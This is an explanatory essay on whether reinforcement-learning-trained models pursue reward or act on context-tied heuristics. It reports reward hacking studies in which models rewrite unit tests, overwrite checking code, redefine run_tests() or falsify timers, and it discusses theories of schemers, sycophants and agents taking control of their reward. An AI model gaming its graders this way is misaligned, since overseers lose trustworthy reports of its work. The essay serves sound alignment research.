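# Do models trained by reinforcement learning pursue reward, or act on heuristics that reward has reinforced?

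## How reward changes a model, and two explanations of what results

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, something scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. AI companies rely on this method heavily to teach language models programming, mathematics and long tasks that involve software tools. The resulting models sometimes do what the score rewards instead of what their developers wanted, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that training has made such a model pursue reward. The other is that reward has only strengthened habits, each tied to the kind of situation in which it was rewarded. The difference matters in practice because a model that pursues reward might behave well only where it expects a score, while a model with a bad habit might repeat it in situations that nobody scores.

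### A model that edits its tests

Suppose developers want to train a model to fix bugs. They give it a faulty program and a set of unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether the program returns the right results. The model gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass when it has finished and 0 if they fail. It can write to every file in the folder, including the test files. In one attempt, it rewrites a test to accept any result. The tests then pass, so the model gets a reward of 1 even though the bug is still there. After many more rounds of training, the model routinely edits the tests.

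Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built almost exactly this situation in *Countdown-Code*. Their models receive two files. One holds an arithmetic puzzle (combine the given numbers, each used once, to reach a target), and the other holds the code that checks the answer. Apart from a small formatting bonus, the training reward depends only on whether the checking code reports success, so a model can earn it by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the check. The researchers also compared each answer with the original puzzle, but used this "true reward" only to count cheating. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The researchers then repeated the experiment after first training the models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, roughly 1.2% of which happened to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that had not cheated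 before, ended up cheating in 96% of its answers.

According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), training setups for software repair usually score the model's final code with hidden tests, and known hacks include modifying or deleting tests, writing code that recognizes the test inputs, and exiting early with a success signal. *Maco-RL* (2026), a training method for software agents, restored the protected test files before scoring so edits to them could not count. Its models also found shortcuts that this did not block, such as looking up the official fix in the project's version history.

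Before any reinforcement learning, developers *pretrain* the model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing. That collection includes a great deal of code and discussion of how people train AI. The result is a *policy*, a rule that turns a situation into probabilities of actions. In this example, the situation is the instructions, the files and whatever the model has written so far. An *episode* is the set of actions that share one reward, here everything from the first file the model opens to the final run of the tests. The *grader* is whatever scores the output, such as unit tests, a human rater, a second language model or a reward model (a model that has learned to predict human ratings). *Outcome-based reinforcement learning* scores only the result of the task,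 for example whether the tests pass, and not the steps the model took to reach it.

### One step of training

After each batch of episodes, the training program computes which change in the parameters would make the model's actions more likely, then moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the update as the product of this direction and a number for how good the action was. The rule goes back to Williams's *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992), and the algorithms that companies use on language models today are refinements of it.

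Reduce the example to one choice, "edit the tests" or "fix the code". Let $p$ be the probability of editing. The model stores this probability as a *logit* $z$, a number that can take any value, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so that $z = 0$ means even odds. Let $a$ be the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Williams's rule for a two-way choice changes the logit by $a\,r\,(1-p)$ when the model edits and receives reward $r$, and by $-a\,r\,p$ when it fixes the code and receives reward $r$. The first case happens with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, so the average change is

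$$p \cdot a\,r_{\text{edit}}(1-p) \;-\; (1-p)\cdot a\,r_{\text{fix}}\,p \;=\; a\,p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{edit}} - r_{\text{fix}}).$$

Suppose $p = 0.5$ and $a = 1$. Editing the tests always works, so $r_{\text{edit}} = 1$. Honest repairs pass half the time, so $r_{\text{fix}}$ averages 0.5. The expected change in the logit is $1 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$, which raises the probability of editing from 0.5 to about 0.53. Repeating the update around 26 times raises it to 0.9.

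The rewards affect training only through their difference. If honest repairs always passed, the difference would be zero and training would not, on average, push the model toward editing. So the hack can spread even when the tests are good, as long as the bugs are hard enough that honest repairs sometimes fail. The size of the push also depends on how often the model already edits. Starting from $p = 0.01$ with the same rewards, the model needs roughly 220 steps before it edits half the time, and a model that never edits never receives a reward for editing. This helps explain why a few cheating examples made such a difference to Khalifa and colleagues' models, but it can't be the full explanation, because Llama3.1-8B went through the same preparation and hardly cheated.

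A real language model has a separate logit for each possible next piece of text. In this case, *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) shows that the logit of a successful action rises and the other logits fall by the same total amount. With two actions, the preference for the successful one grows twice as fast as in the calculation above, but the reasoning is otherwise the same.

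Reward is a multiplier in the formula, and the policy does not receive it as an input when choosing an action. The training program computes the reward after the episode and uses it to alter the parameters, so the next episode starts with the new parameters but no record of the reward. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) describes this kind of training as more like breeding from the dogs that happened to sit than giving dogs biscuits for sitting. Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that raises expected reward, so it is fair to say that the *algorithm* pursues reward, but the proof does not establish whether the resulting policy does.

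A model can still have information about reward. Its pretraining data includes text about graders and reinforcement learning, and the instructions for a task often mention how someone will check the work.

### Two explanations that fit the same training

Suppose that after training, the model edits the tests nearly every time they fail. The first explanation is that the model has learned a *heuristic*, a tendency to act in a certain way when certain cues are present. Failing tests prompt it to edit them, and it doesn't think about reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) is the best-known statement of this view. The second explanation is that the model edits the tests because it expects the grader to reward a passing run. If it expected a different action to be rewarded, it would take that action instead. This explanation allows that the model wants reward for its own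 sake or for some further purpose.

"Expects" need not imply anything like human anticipation. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) say a model has a motivation if its choices are the ones it would make to bring about a certain result given its beliefs. They mean this to describe how the model responds to its inputs, and don't claim that the model has a distinct component for wanting things.

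The update can produce either kind of model. An episode has one reward, which strengthens all the decisions in it, including any reasoning before the edit. If the model wrote "the tests fail, so change the tests" or "the grader only looks at whether the tests pass", training makes that line of thought more likely.

We also can't tell from the model's behavior which of the two has happened. In the example, editing the tests earns reward in every episode where they fail. A model that responds to the failing tests and a model that responds to the expected score therefore edit in the same episodes with the same probability, and they get the same rewards. The formula above depends only on $p$ and the two rewards, not on why $p$ has its value. Training may still favor one kind of model, because one rule can be easier for a neural network to learn than another, but we couldn't detect this from a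 record of actions and scores.

An older experiment shows how such a difference can stay hidden. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and it learned to do this well. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the researchers could distinguish them only by testing the agent on levels unlike those in training.

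Even behavior that seems to show which explanation is right tends to fit both. In *Steering RL Training*, the small model Qwen3-4B solved programming puzzles. Its instructions mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could define this function itself. Before training, it cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of answers. It learned to replace the function within 80 to 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and after 200 steps it cheated successfully in about 79% of answers. In a further 14%, it replaced the function even though its solution was correct. This could be a habit, but a model that wants the reward and is unsure of its solution would also replace the function, to be safe. *Steering RL Training* varied the function's name in the final evaluation, which rules out a habit tied to the exact name `run_tests`, but not a habit of replacing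 whichever function will evaluate the answer.

Adding more varied training does not obviously help tell the two kinds of model apart. Suppose developers include episodes in which a reviewer reads every change and gives no reward for altered tests. The two kinds of model behave differently at first, but training then corrects the habit, for instance into "edit failing tests unless there is a reviewer", and their behavior matches again. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that training does not penalize a model that correctly anticipates the grader. Mallen argues more generally, in *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, that under a given training process, every motivation that earns the highest possible score leads to the same behavior in training, and that these motivations produce different behavior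 only in deployment. Real training stops well short of the highest possible score, so some differences should remain, but they are hard to interpret because a clumsy reward-pursuer and a well-tuned set of habits can make similar mistakes.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from using *reward hacking* to mean several things. The phrase covers any way of getting high reward that the developers did not intend. Khalifa and colleagues count a case as reward hacking when the training reward is 1 and the true reward is 0, which is easy to measure. Some researchers distinguish two kinds. *Specification gaming* is producing an unintended solution that scores well, such as a program that contains the expected test answers and computes nothing. *Reward tampering* is interfering with the mechanism that computes or delivers the reward.

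Khalifa and colleagues' models split along this line. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the cheating examples, almost always overwrote the checking code. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, never edited the checking code and instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Overwriting the checking code is reward tampering, since that code is the grader, while changing the target is closer to specification gaming. The boundary is not sharp, and an author who reserves "tampering" for attacks on the program that records the reward would call test editing specification gaming. Both terms describe what a model did, not why, and a model can tamper with its grader out of habit.

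Højmark and colleagues define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. They include graders that operate outside training, such as a monitor that watches a model in use. The degree can vary with the setting, so the same model might reason about graders in programming tasks and act on habit in ordinary conversation. In their example, a reward-seeker that believes its reward depends on certain unit tests may go to great lengths to make them pass, and it would put that effort elsewhere if it came to believe that the tests no longer counted.

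Reward hacking does not imply reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests as "skip". The model reliably hacks the reward, but it may do so without reasoning about how the reward is computed. Older game-playing agents are clearer examples. An agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race, and it had no concept of a grader.

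Reward-seeking does not imply reward hacking either. If the test files are locked and the tests are thorough, the surest way to a high score is to fix the bug, so a reward-seeker will fix it and show no sign of hacking. Højmark and colleagues do expect the two to go together in practice. They argue that a model capable of sophisticated hacks across many different tasks is more likely to be working from a general idea of what graders reward. That is plausible for a model that finds a new hack in each new setting, but there is much less reason to suspect reward-seeking in a model that uses one hack everywhere, such as editing the tests.

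## The case that reward leaves behind heuristics tied to context

A model that uses one hack everywhere fits the account of reinforcement learning that Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, gave in 2022 in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He wrote it to correct what he saw as the common mistake of thinking that trained agents try to maximize reward. A standard textbook introduces reinforcement learning as learning how to act so as to "maximize a numerical reward signal", and well-known survey articles describe the agent's job in much the same way. Turner, who had done a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, had himself taken such sentences to describe trained agents. He came to think that they are true, at most, of the training algorithm.

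### What Turner means by a reward optimizer

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward when it must choose between reward and completing the task. Suppose one of the tests in the bug-fixing example is wrong, so that a proper repair fails it and earns 0, while rewriting the test to accept anything earns 1 and leaves the bug in place. A reward optimizer rewrites the test. The definition covers only the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally.

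A model that edits tests out of habit would make the same choice here, so behavior in one setting can't show that a model is a reward optimizer. The word "reliably" in the definition therefore has to cover many kinds of task, including some where acting on habit would earn less reward. The definition also doesn't specify a motive. It includes models that want high scores only to avoid modification, as well as models that want them for their own sake.

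Turner denied only that agents trained by reinforcement learning with neural networks would come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily". He expected generally intelligent agents to have some secondary interest in reward, much as most people care somewhat about pleasure without organizing their lives around it.

### Reward as a "cognition-updater"

The word "reward" suggests something pleasant that the agent receives and wants more of. Turner proposes replacing it with "cognition-updater", which describes only what reward does. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. Each press runs an update that strengthens the computations that produced the action. The robot was processing images of trash and bins at the time, so the update strengthens something like "when the trash detector fires near the center of the camera image, grab". No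 computation about the button contributed to the action, so the update doesn't strengthen any.

Suppose the robot becomes capable enough to work out that pressing the button would trigger an update, and that the update would make it press the button more often in future. Turner questions whether this would lead it to press, because its decisions come from computations that past updates have strengthened, and those are about trash. Knowing that the button causes updates is not a motive to press it unless something the robot has learned makes it one.

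An obvious objection is that the robot might have started out with a thought like "if putting trash away will lead to reward, grab it". Turner replied in 2022 that a robot working in a blue room might equally have started out with "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, grab it". He saw no more reason to expect training to produce a robot devoted to reward than one devoted to blue walls. He accepted that if thoughts about reward occurred, training would strengthen them. For example, someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be becomes a little more likely to act for the sake of reward. He also accepted that a robot that bumped into the reward button by accident early in training would become more likely to seek reward. He advised keeping the button away from the robot until it can foresee the effects of pressing it, just as one would keep cocaine away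 from a baby.

Turner has a separate argument for more capable agents. An agent that cares about putting trash away, and can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a button-presser, has a reason not to press, because it would then leave the trash on the floor. He thinks this is why most people who understand addictive drugs avoid them. This argument assumes much more than the previous one, because the agent must be able to foresee consequences, which a set of reflexes can't do, and must already have goals about the future. Turner expected training to produce such goals, each active in certain situations, and called them *shards*. He has since become less committed to this view, because he no longer expects the networks themselves to be agents in this sense.

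Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, pointed out that an agent that cares about trash might also seize the button to stop anyone else from altering its values. Pope counted this as power-seeking, not reward-seeking, but someone who only saw the agent grab the button would have trouble telling the two apart.

### Rewards the agent never finds

Reinforcement learning has theorems showing that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward possible. If they applied to real training, it wouldn't matter which thoughts the agent started with. Turner's example is *value iteration*, which keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much reward is obtainable from each state $s$ and repeatedly improves all the estimates:

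$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V_k(s') \,\right]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$, $s'$ is the state that follows, and $\gamma$ is a discount applied to later rewards, say 0.9. Suppose that one action at the start gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Another begins a chain of three steps, of which only the last gives a reward, of 10. All estimates begin at zero. After one round, the state just before the reward of 10 has a value of 10. After two, the state before that has a value of 9. After three, the starting state has a value of 8.1, which is more than 1, and from then on the computed policy takes the chain.

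The calculation covers every state, whether or not any agent has been there. If human learning worked this way, Turner says, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually draw everyone to it. A policy trained by Williams's method learns only from what it does. If it takes each of the three unfamiliar steps with a probability of one in a thousand, it completes the chain about once in a billion episodes, and training does nothing to make the chain more likely until then. Turner adds that an AI acting in the real world couldn't try every action even once, because some would destroy it. The theorems' conditions therefore don't hold for a real agent, so the theorems can't show that it will discover the most rewarding course of action, such as seizing its own reward button.

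The argument from limited exploration is more convincing for robots than for language models that write code. Developers can run a language model through millions of episodes in disposable copies of a file system, where nothing it breaks matters. Many hacks are also easy to find. Khalifa and colleagues put eight models straight into reinforcement learning, and two discovered how to cheat. Limited exploration therefore gives some protection against long or improbable routes to reward, such as locating and altering the program that records it, but little against rewriting a test file in the working folder.

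### Selection for reward and for whatever comes with it

Training keeps what earns reward and discards what doesn't, but Turner argues that this doesn't imply that the resulting agents pursue reward, because the same inference fails for evolution. Natural selection favored *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly success in passing on copies of one's genes, including through relatives. It produced people who want food, sex, friends and children, and few of them make decisions by asking how many copies of their genes will result.

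The evolution comparison refutes that inference, but it is much weaker as a guide to what will happen with AI. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not favor thoughts about it, whereas a language model has read a great deal about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Genes also shape behavior indirectly, by building a brain that then does its own learning, while reinforcement learning directly changes the network that makes the decisions.

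Turner also explains what selection for reward is selecting. Suppose that during training the agent gets a reward of 1 exactly when it reaches a goal, and that the goal is always the only red object around. Then for every possible policy,

$$\text{average reward} = P(\text{reaches the goal}) = P(\text{reaches the red object}).$$

When reaching the goal and reaching red objects both coincide with reward, training that favors a high average reward favors them just as strongly. Turner expects most tasks to have many such correlates of reward, and so sees no reason for selection to favor agents that pursue reward over agents that pursue one of its correlates.

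The equation holds only if reward and its correlate always occur together. In programming tasks with editable tests, a model can earn reward without fixing the bug, so training selects against "fix the bug" but not against "make the tests pass", which still accompanies reward in every episode. Turner's argument still holds, but it becomes less reassuring, because the more often training separates reward from some correlate, the more closely the remaining correlates track reward. A model that will do anything to make the tests pass isn't a reward optimizer by Turner's definition if it ignores other ways of getting reward, but developers would find it almost as troublesome.

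### A maze-solving network with two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, looked for context-dependent goals in a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. During training the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, but in the tests it could be anywhere. Like the coin-collecting agent, the network sometimes ignored the object it had been rewarded for reaching and went to where that object had been during training.

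The researchers collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would have that accuracy. A statistical model predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance mattered even after allowing for the number of steps. Walls can make nearby cheese a long walk away, so this suggests that seeing cheese close by triggers the pursuit, however long the walk is.

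Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network and found that, at a layer about halfway through, 11 of the 128 *channels* (grids of numbers that roughly correspond to positions in the maze) had high values where the cheese was. When they replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze whose cheese was elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 numbers was often enough to send the network to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese.

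Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals, depending on context. The statistical evidence for this is moderate, because the three distances leave more than one outcome in six unexplained, and a network with a single rule that weighs the corner against the cheese might produce similar results. Still, the network passed up reachable cheese in over a quarter of the mazes, so it plainly wasn't pursuing reward in any general sense.

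The network is also very unlike the systems now in dispute. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers (a type suited to images), which makes it about 2,000 times smaller than Qwen2.5-7B, itself a small language model. It learned one game from scratch, and nothing in its input referred to reward or to a grader. The result supports Turner's account of learners that have no concept of reward, but it can't show whether a learner with that concept would use it.

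### A learner that works out where the reward is

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods. These adjust the policy directly from rewards, as Williams's rule does, without first learning to predict what each action would lead to. Most reinforcement learning on language models is model-free. In an earlier exchange with the writer Gwern Branwen, Turner had accepted that a program that searches possible futures for the one with the most reward does optimize reward.

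Turner and Gwern still disagreed about AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's Go and chess program, which combines search with a neural network. Turner doesn't count it as optimizing reward, because its search relies mainly on the network's learned estimates of who is winning. Gwern replies that the longer the search runs, the more it corrects those estimates. He adds that Go programs of this type would give up territory when they were ahead to make the win safer, because only the win counted.

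Gwern also argues that Turner's claim fails even when limited to model-free methods, because a model-free method can train a network that does the planning itself. His example, which he credits to the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, is a machine with two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no input, trained with Williams's rule, learns to pull the left lever because that one gives the reward. If someone swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left and needs many updates to unlearn the habit, then has to start over after the next swap, all of which Turner's account predicts.

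Gwern then changes the network but keeps the training rule. The new network is *recurrent*, meaning it carries information forward from one step to the next. It receives a record of its past rewards as input, and the levers swap repeatedly during training. After training, the researchers freeze its parameters, so it can no longer learn through updates. When the levers swap again, it pulls the wrong one perhaps five times and then switches to the other.

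The delay can be explained by the odds. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. Each failure is then four times as likely if the levers have swapped as if they haven't. If the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 500, four failures bring them to 256 to 500, which still favors staying, and a fifth brings them to 1,024 to 500, which favors switching. Nothing in Williams's rule refers to levers or odds, but the network learns to behave as if it were estimating the odds because doing so led to more reward in training. Gwern makes the same point about evolution, which can't plan but produced people who plan many moves ahead to win a game of Go.

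So a policy trained by a simple rule could still pursue reward. It is harder to say how often this happens. Fast switching doesn't prove that the network is planning, since the rule "keep the same lever if recent rewards add up to enough, otherwise switch" would do about as well. Gwern notes that one could replace the network with a rule like this to save computation. The game also can't show whether the network would prefer reward to completing its task, because getting reward is the task.

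Another participant, who sided with Turner, argued that planning prevails only if the planner's predictions are very accurate, nothing in its environment exploits its prediction errors, and no simpler policy does better with the same computation. Gwern thought these conditions were either easy to meet or just as much a problem for agents that don't plan, and pointed out that the strongest Go programs do plan.

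Language-model training makes fixed habits less useful than they are in a single game. The tasks vary widely, and the instructions and test files often show how the grader will check the work. Gwern notes that if an input showed the network which lever gives reward, it could switch levers without a single failure. A test file that the model can read provides the same kind of information.

### Models that have read about reward

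Turner's comparison with blue walls assumed that an agent is no more likely to think about reward at the start of training than about the color of the room. This assumption is reasonable for a robot or a maze network that starts from random parameters. He argued in 2022 that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent began pursuing it early, and that agents wouldn't know about reward at that stage. People likewise come to value their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

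Language models know about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner has withdrawn this argument. He says he didn't yet understand language models well when he made it and was picturing robots that learn from scratch. The original essay did mention that pretraining would change the starting point in a way he hadn't analyzed.

What training reinforces depends heavily on what the model already does, as with editing tests. If a pretrained model reasons about what the grader will check in one attempt out of a hundred, and those attempts succeed more often, training can make that reasoning routine. *Reward is not the optimization target* also considers the effect of training on many kinds of task, which matters more once the model knows about reward. Each task strengthens its own tricks, but all of them can strengthen a general interest in reward. Turner countered that broad training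 selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. Both points seem right, and they leave open which tendency grows faster.

### What Turner defends now

In December 2025 Turner responded to people who had asked whether reward hacking by language models had proved him wrong. He had nearly agreed that it had, and had drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had failed. He then decided that the essay had never been about the behavior in question. In his view, models had almost always been caught at specification gaming, such as hardcoding test answers, whereas he had denied that they would pursue the reward signal itself. He still defends three claims:

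- Reward is not, by definition, what a trained agent optimizes.
- In realistic settings, reward functions don't represent goals.
- Systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimize the reward signal.

The claim about definitions is the most secure, though Turner reports that he had to argue for it with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, after Bengio gave a talk presenting reward maximization as the expected result of training. The claim also rules out very little. Olli Järviniemi, who wrote an admiring review of the essay, later added that reward-seeking is entirely compatible with its point and that he considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely.

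The claim that reward functions don't represent goals is about how developers use them. Developers often reward intermediate steps, such as a robot moving closer to a bin, to speed up learning, not because anyone values the steps themselves.

Only the remaining claim is a prediction about what training produces. Turner's main evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in 8 of about 33,000 trials. He acknowledged that researchers had no comparable evidence about models that pursue reward without tampering. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" to mean doing well, repeating a pattern from its pretraining data, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

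Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons. First, pretraining data contains many descriptions of clever AIs that pursue reward, and a model that sees itself as a clever AI may act like them. Second, setting language models' priorities has proved easier than he expected, and he thinks developers could instruct or train them to prioritize reward. Third, models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about it.

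He nonetheless predicts that reinforcement learning won't "spontaneously" produce a reward optimizer, and he published criteria for judging this. The first question resolves to yes if a peer-reviewed paper, a major lab's technical report or a credible replication demonstrates a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets all of these conditions:

- When it has a clear choice between increasing the reward signal without completing the task and completing the task without increasing the signal, it chooses the signal more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks.
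- The behavior emerged from standard reinforcement learning, and not from an instruction to maximize reward or from finetuning on demonstrations of reward maximization.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task doesn't count.

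A second question is whether the behavior came from reinforcement learning rather than from what the model had read about AI. It resolves to yes if the first question does and researchers also replicate the result in a model whose training data contained no text about AI, show that the behavior persists after they reliably remove the model's stereotypes of badly behaved AI, or credibly trace the behavior to reinforcement learning alone.

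Khalifa and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows how hard the criteria are to meet. The model tried to influence the reward signal by overwriting the checking code. But it had seen examples of cheating before reinforcement learning, and it faced only one kind of puzzle. An honest solution would also have earned the same reward, so the model never had to choose between reward and the task.

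The condition about influencing the signal may be hard to apply. One reader of Turner's 2025 post raised the case of a model that was supposed to speed up a function but instead overwrote the timer to report zero seconds. Another reader thought the timer was an input to the reward function, like a camera, and not part of the reward function itself. On that reading, the model was gaming the specification, even though it had falsified the measurement its reward depended on.

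The same condition also makes the forecast narrower than Turner's 2022 definition. A model might knowingly submit wrong answers in every kind of task because it expects the grader to accept them, without ever tampering with the reward signal. It would be a reward optimizer under Turner's definition, but it would probably not count toward a yes on the forecast unless judges treated the answers as deceiving the grader. Højmark and colleagues have since found that a model's tendency to side with its grader rose over the course of reinforcement learning. That is evidence about pursuit of reward without tampering, which Turner said was missing in 2025, but it would not by itself meet his criteria.

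## The case that training produces models that pursue reward

Turner's 2023 note limited his essay to learners that don't plan. The opposing argument begins with agents that plan. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyze an advanced agent that plans in an unfamiliar environment and has to learn its goal from data. When people send it a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, the agent has to work out what that something is.

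### What the reward was for

Suppose a screen shows a number between 0 and 1 for how well things are going. A camera films the screen, and a program passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent could explain its past rewards by how well things were going or by the number the camera saw. Both explanations predict every reward correctly until someone interferes with the camera. To find out which is right, the agent can hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. If it then gets a high reward, the first explanation is wrong.

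Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and that no observation can refute this, because someone or something sent every reward the agent has received. An agent that believes this has a reason to take control of how its reward arrives. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the researchers' conclusion that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy.

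This argument applies to an agent that treats reward as evidence about its goal. It therefore fits Gwern's lever-pulling network, which receives its past rewards as input, better than it fits a language model, which normally doesn't. It also assumes the agent is curious enough to run the experiment with the card, or at least cares about the result. An agent that never interferes with the camera gets no evidence to distinguish the two explanations.

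### Playing the training game

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra made a case that fits language models more closely. Cotra considers what would happen if developers used human feedback to train one powerful network on a wide variety of difficult tasks, such as software development, novel-writing and game play. A model that can do all this will also understand a good deal about the people who judge its work, including what they tend to miss. A model that uses this understanding to get high scores while appearing to do what its developers want is, in Cotra's term, "playing the training game".

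The argument depends on raters making mistakes. Suppose they misjudge 5% of tasks, and on those tasks an honest report scores 0.4 while a report written to please them scores 0.9. The two kinds of report score the same on all other tasks, so the pleasing policy averages only 0.025 more. With a learning rate of 1, the formula for test editing predicts that this difference would take a model from even odds of pleasing raters to 90% in about 530 updates, compared with around 26 in the original example. The pressure is therefore weak but steady. If developers learn to catch half of these cases, the pressure halves, but the pleasing behavior survives in the cases they still miss.

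Cotra's argument gives a good reason to doubt that training with a flawed grader will produce a model that does exactly what its developers intended, but a weaker reason to think the model's goal will be reward. A model that had learned a dozen separate ways of pleasing raters could get just as much reward. Cotra also distinguishes a "sycophant", whose goal is a good score, from a "schemer", which gets good scores as a means to some other goal.

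### How far ahead the goal reaches

If a model does pursue reward, the time span over which it does so matters. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the *incentivized episode* as the stretch of time after an action over which training actively punishes the model for failing to optimize. If training runs from January to July, nothing that happens after July can affect an update, so the incentivized episode lasts six months at most. It is usually much shorter, and for a language model that gets one reward at the end of each programming task, it is often just the task.

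This makes *reward on the episode* a plausible goal, because it covers the same period as the training signal. A model that cared only about its next line of code would lose reward, while one that cared about next year would earn no extra reward but wouldn't be penalized either. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. "Get the most coins in ten minutes" and "get the most coins over all time" can earn the same reward, and the updates depend only on what happens in those ten minutes. Reward on the episode is therefore the least ambitious goal that earns full reward, but showing that training favors it would take a further argument.

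Carlsmith also describes an experiment that shows how the training algorithm can change the horizon. Each day an agent chooses between 1 point for itself and 10 points for the agent that will act the next day. If every day's agent is generous, each gets 10 points, and if none is, each gets 1, but an agent that is generous gives up a point that day. Krueger and colleagues found in 2020 that simple policy-gradient agents learn to take the single point, as expected if training responds only to reward within the day. Some agents trained with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, instead learned to be generous almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm was set to ignore later days.

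Language-model training mostly uses policy gradients, so the experiment gives some reason to expect a short horizon. Carlsmith warns that a second layer of selection can still favor a longer one. Suppose developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keep only the agent that does best in the last game. An agent that gave up points in early games to do better in the last one would have an advantage, even if the updates treated each game as a separate episode. AI companies do something similar when they train several versions of a model and release the one they like best.

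### From a motive to influence in deployment

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* combines these arguments in one causal diagram. Mallen and Shlegeris define *cognitive patterns* as computations in the network that affect its behavior, such as Turner's rule for grabbing trash or a motive to get reward. A pattern's *influence* is how much the model's choices depend on it and in how many situations. Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence.

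Their diagram follows a model that learns to program. Its reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. The model's actions affect the code, which affects both parts of the reward. The reward then strengthens the patterns that led to those actions. Patterns with more influence at the end of training have more influence in deployment, when people use the model for real work. That influence has further effects, such as giving the model more or less power in the long run.

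To predict how a motive will fare, one finds its object on the diagram and asks whether pursuing it would lead to more influence in deployment. Three kinds of motive do as well as possible:

- *Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment itself, or something that comes shortly before it in the chain, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want something that comes after it. A model that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible needs to be in use to bring that about, so it has a reason to score well in training.
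- *Kludges* are bundles of narrow motives that together produce the highest-scoring behavior. One might consist of passing every test, including the wrong ones, and writing in the tone that the reward model likes.

Following instructions, the motive developers usually intend, isn't on the list, because a model that passes a faulty test gets more reward than one that fixes the bug correctly. The difference can be small, and Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to eliminate every motive that gets less than the maximum reward. They also describe *inoculation prompting*, in which developers change the training instructions to permit the behavior that the grader rewards, so that a model that follows instructions loses no reward.

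The diagram also shows why whether training strengthens a motive can depend on what the model is able to do. Suppose a model wants the log file to record a high reward, but the log is only a copy that training doesn't use. If the model can edit the log, it will do that, and training won't strengthen the motive. If it can't, the best way to get a high number into the log is to pass the tests, so training strengthens the motive just as it would a desire for reward.

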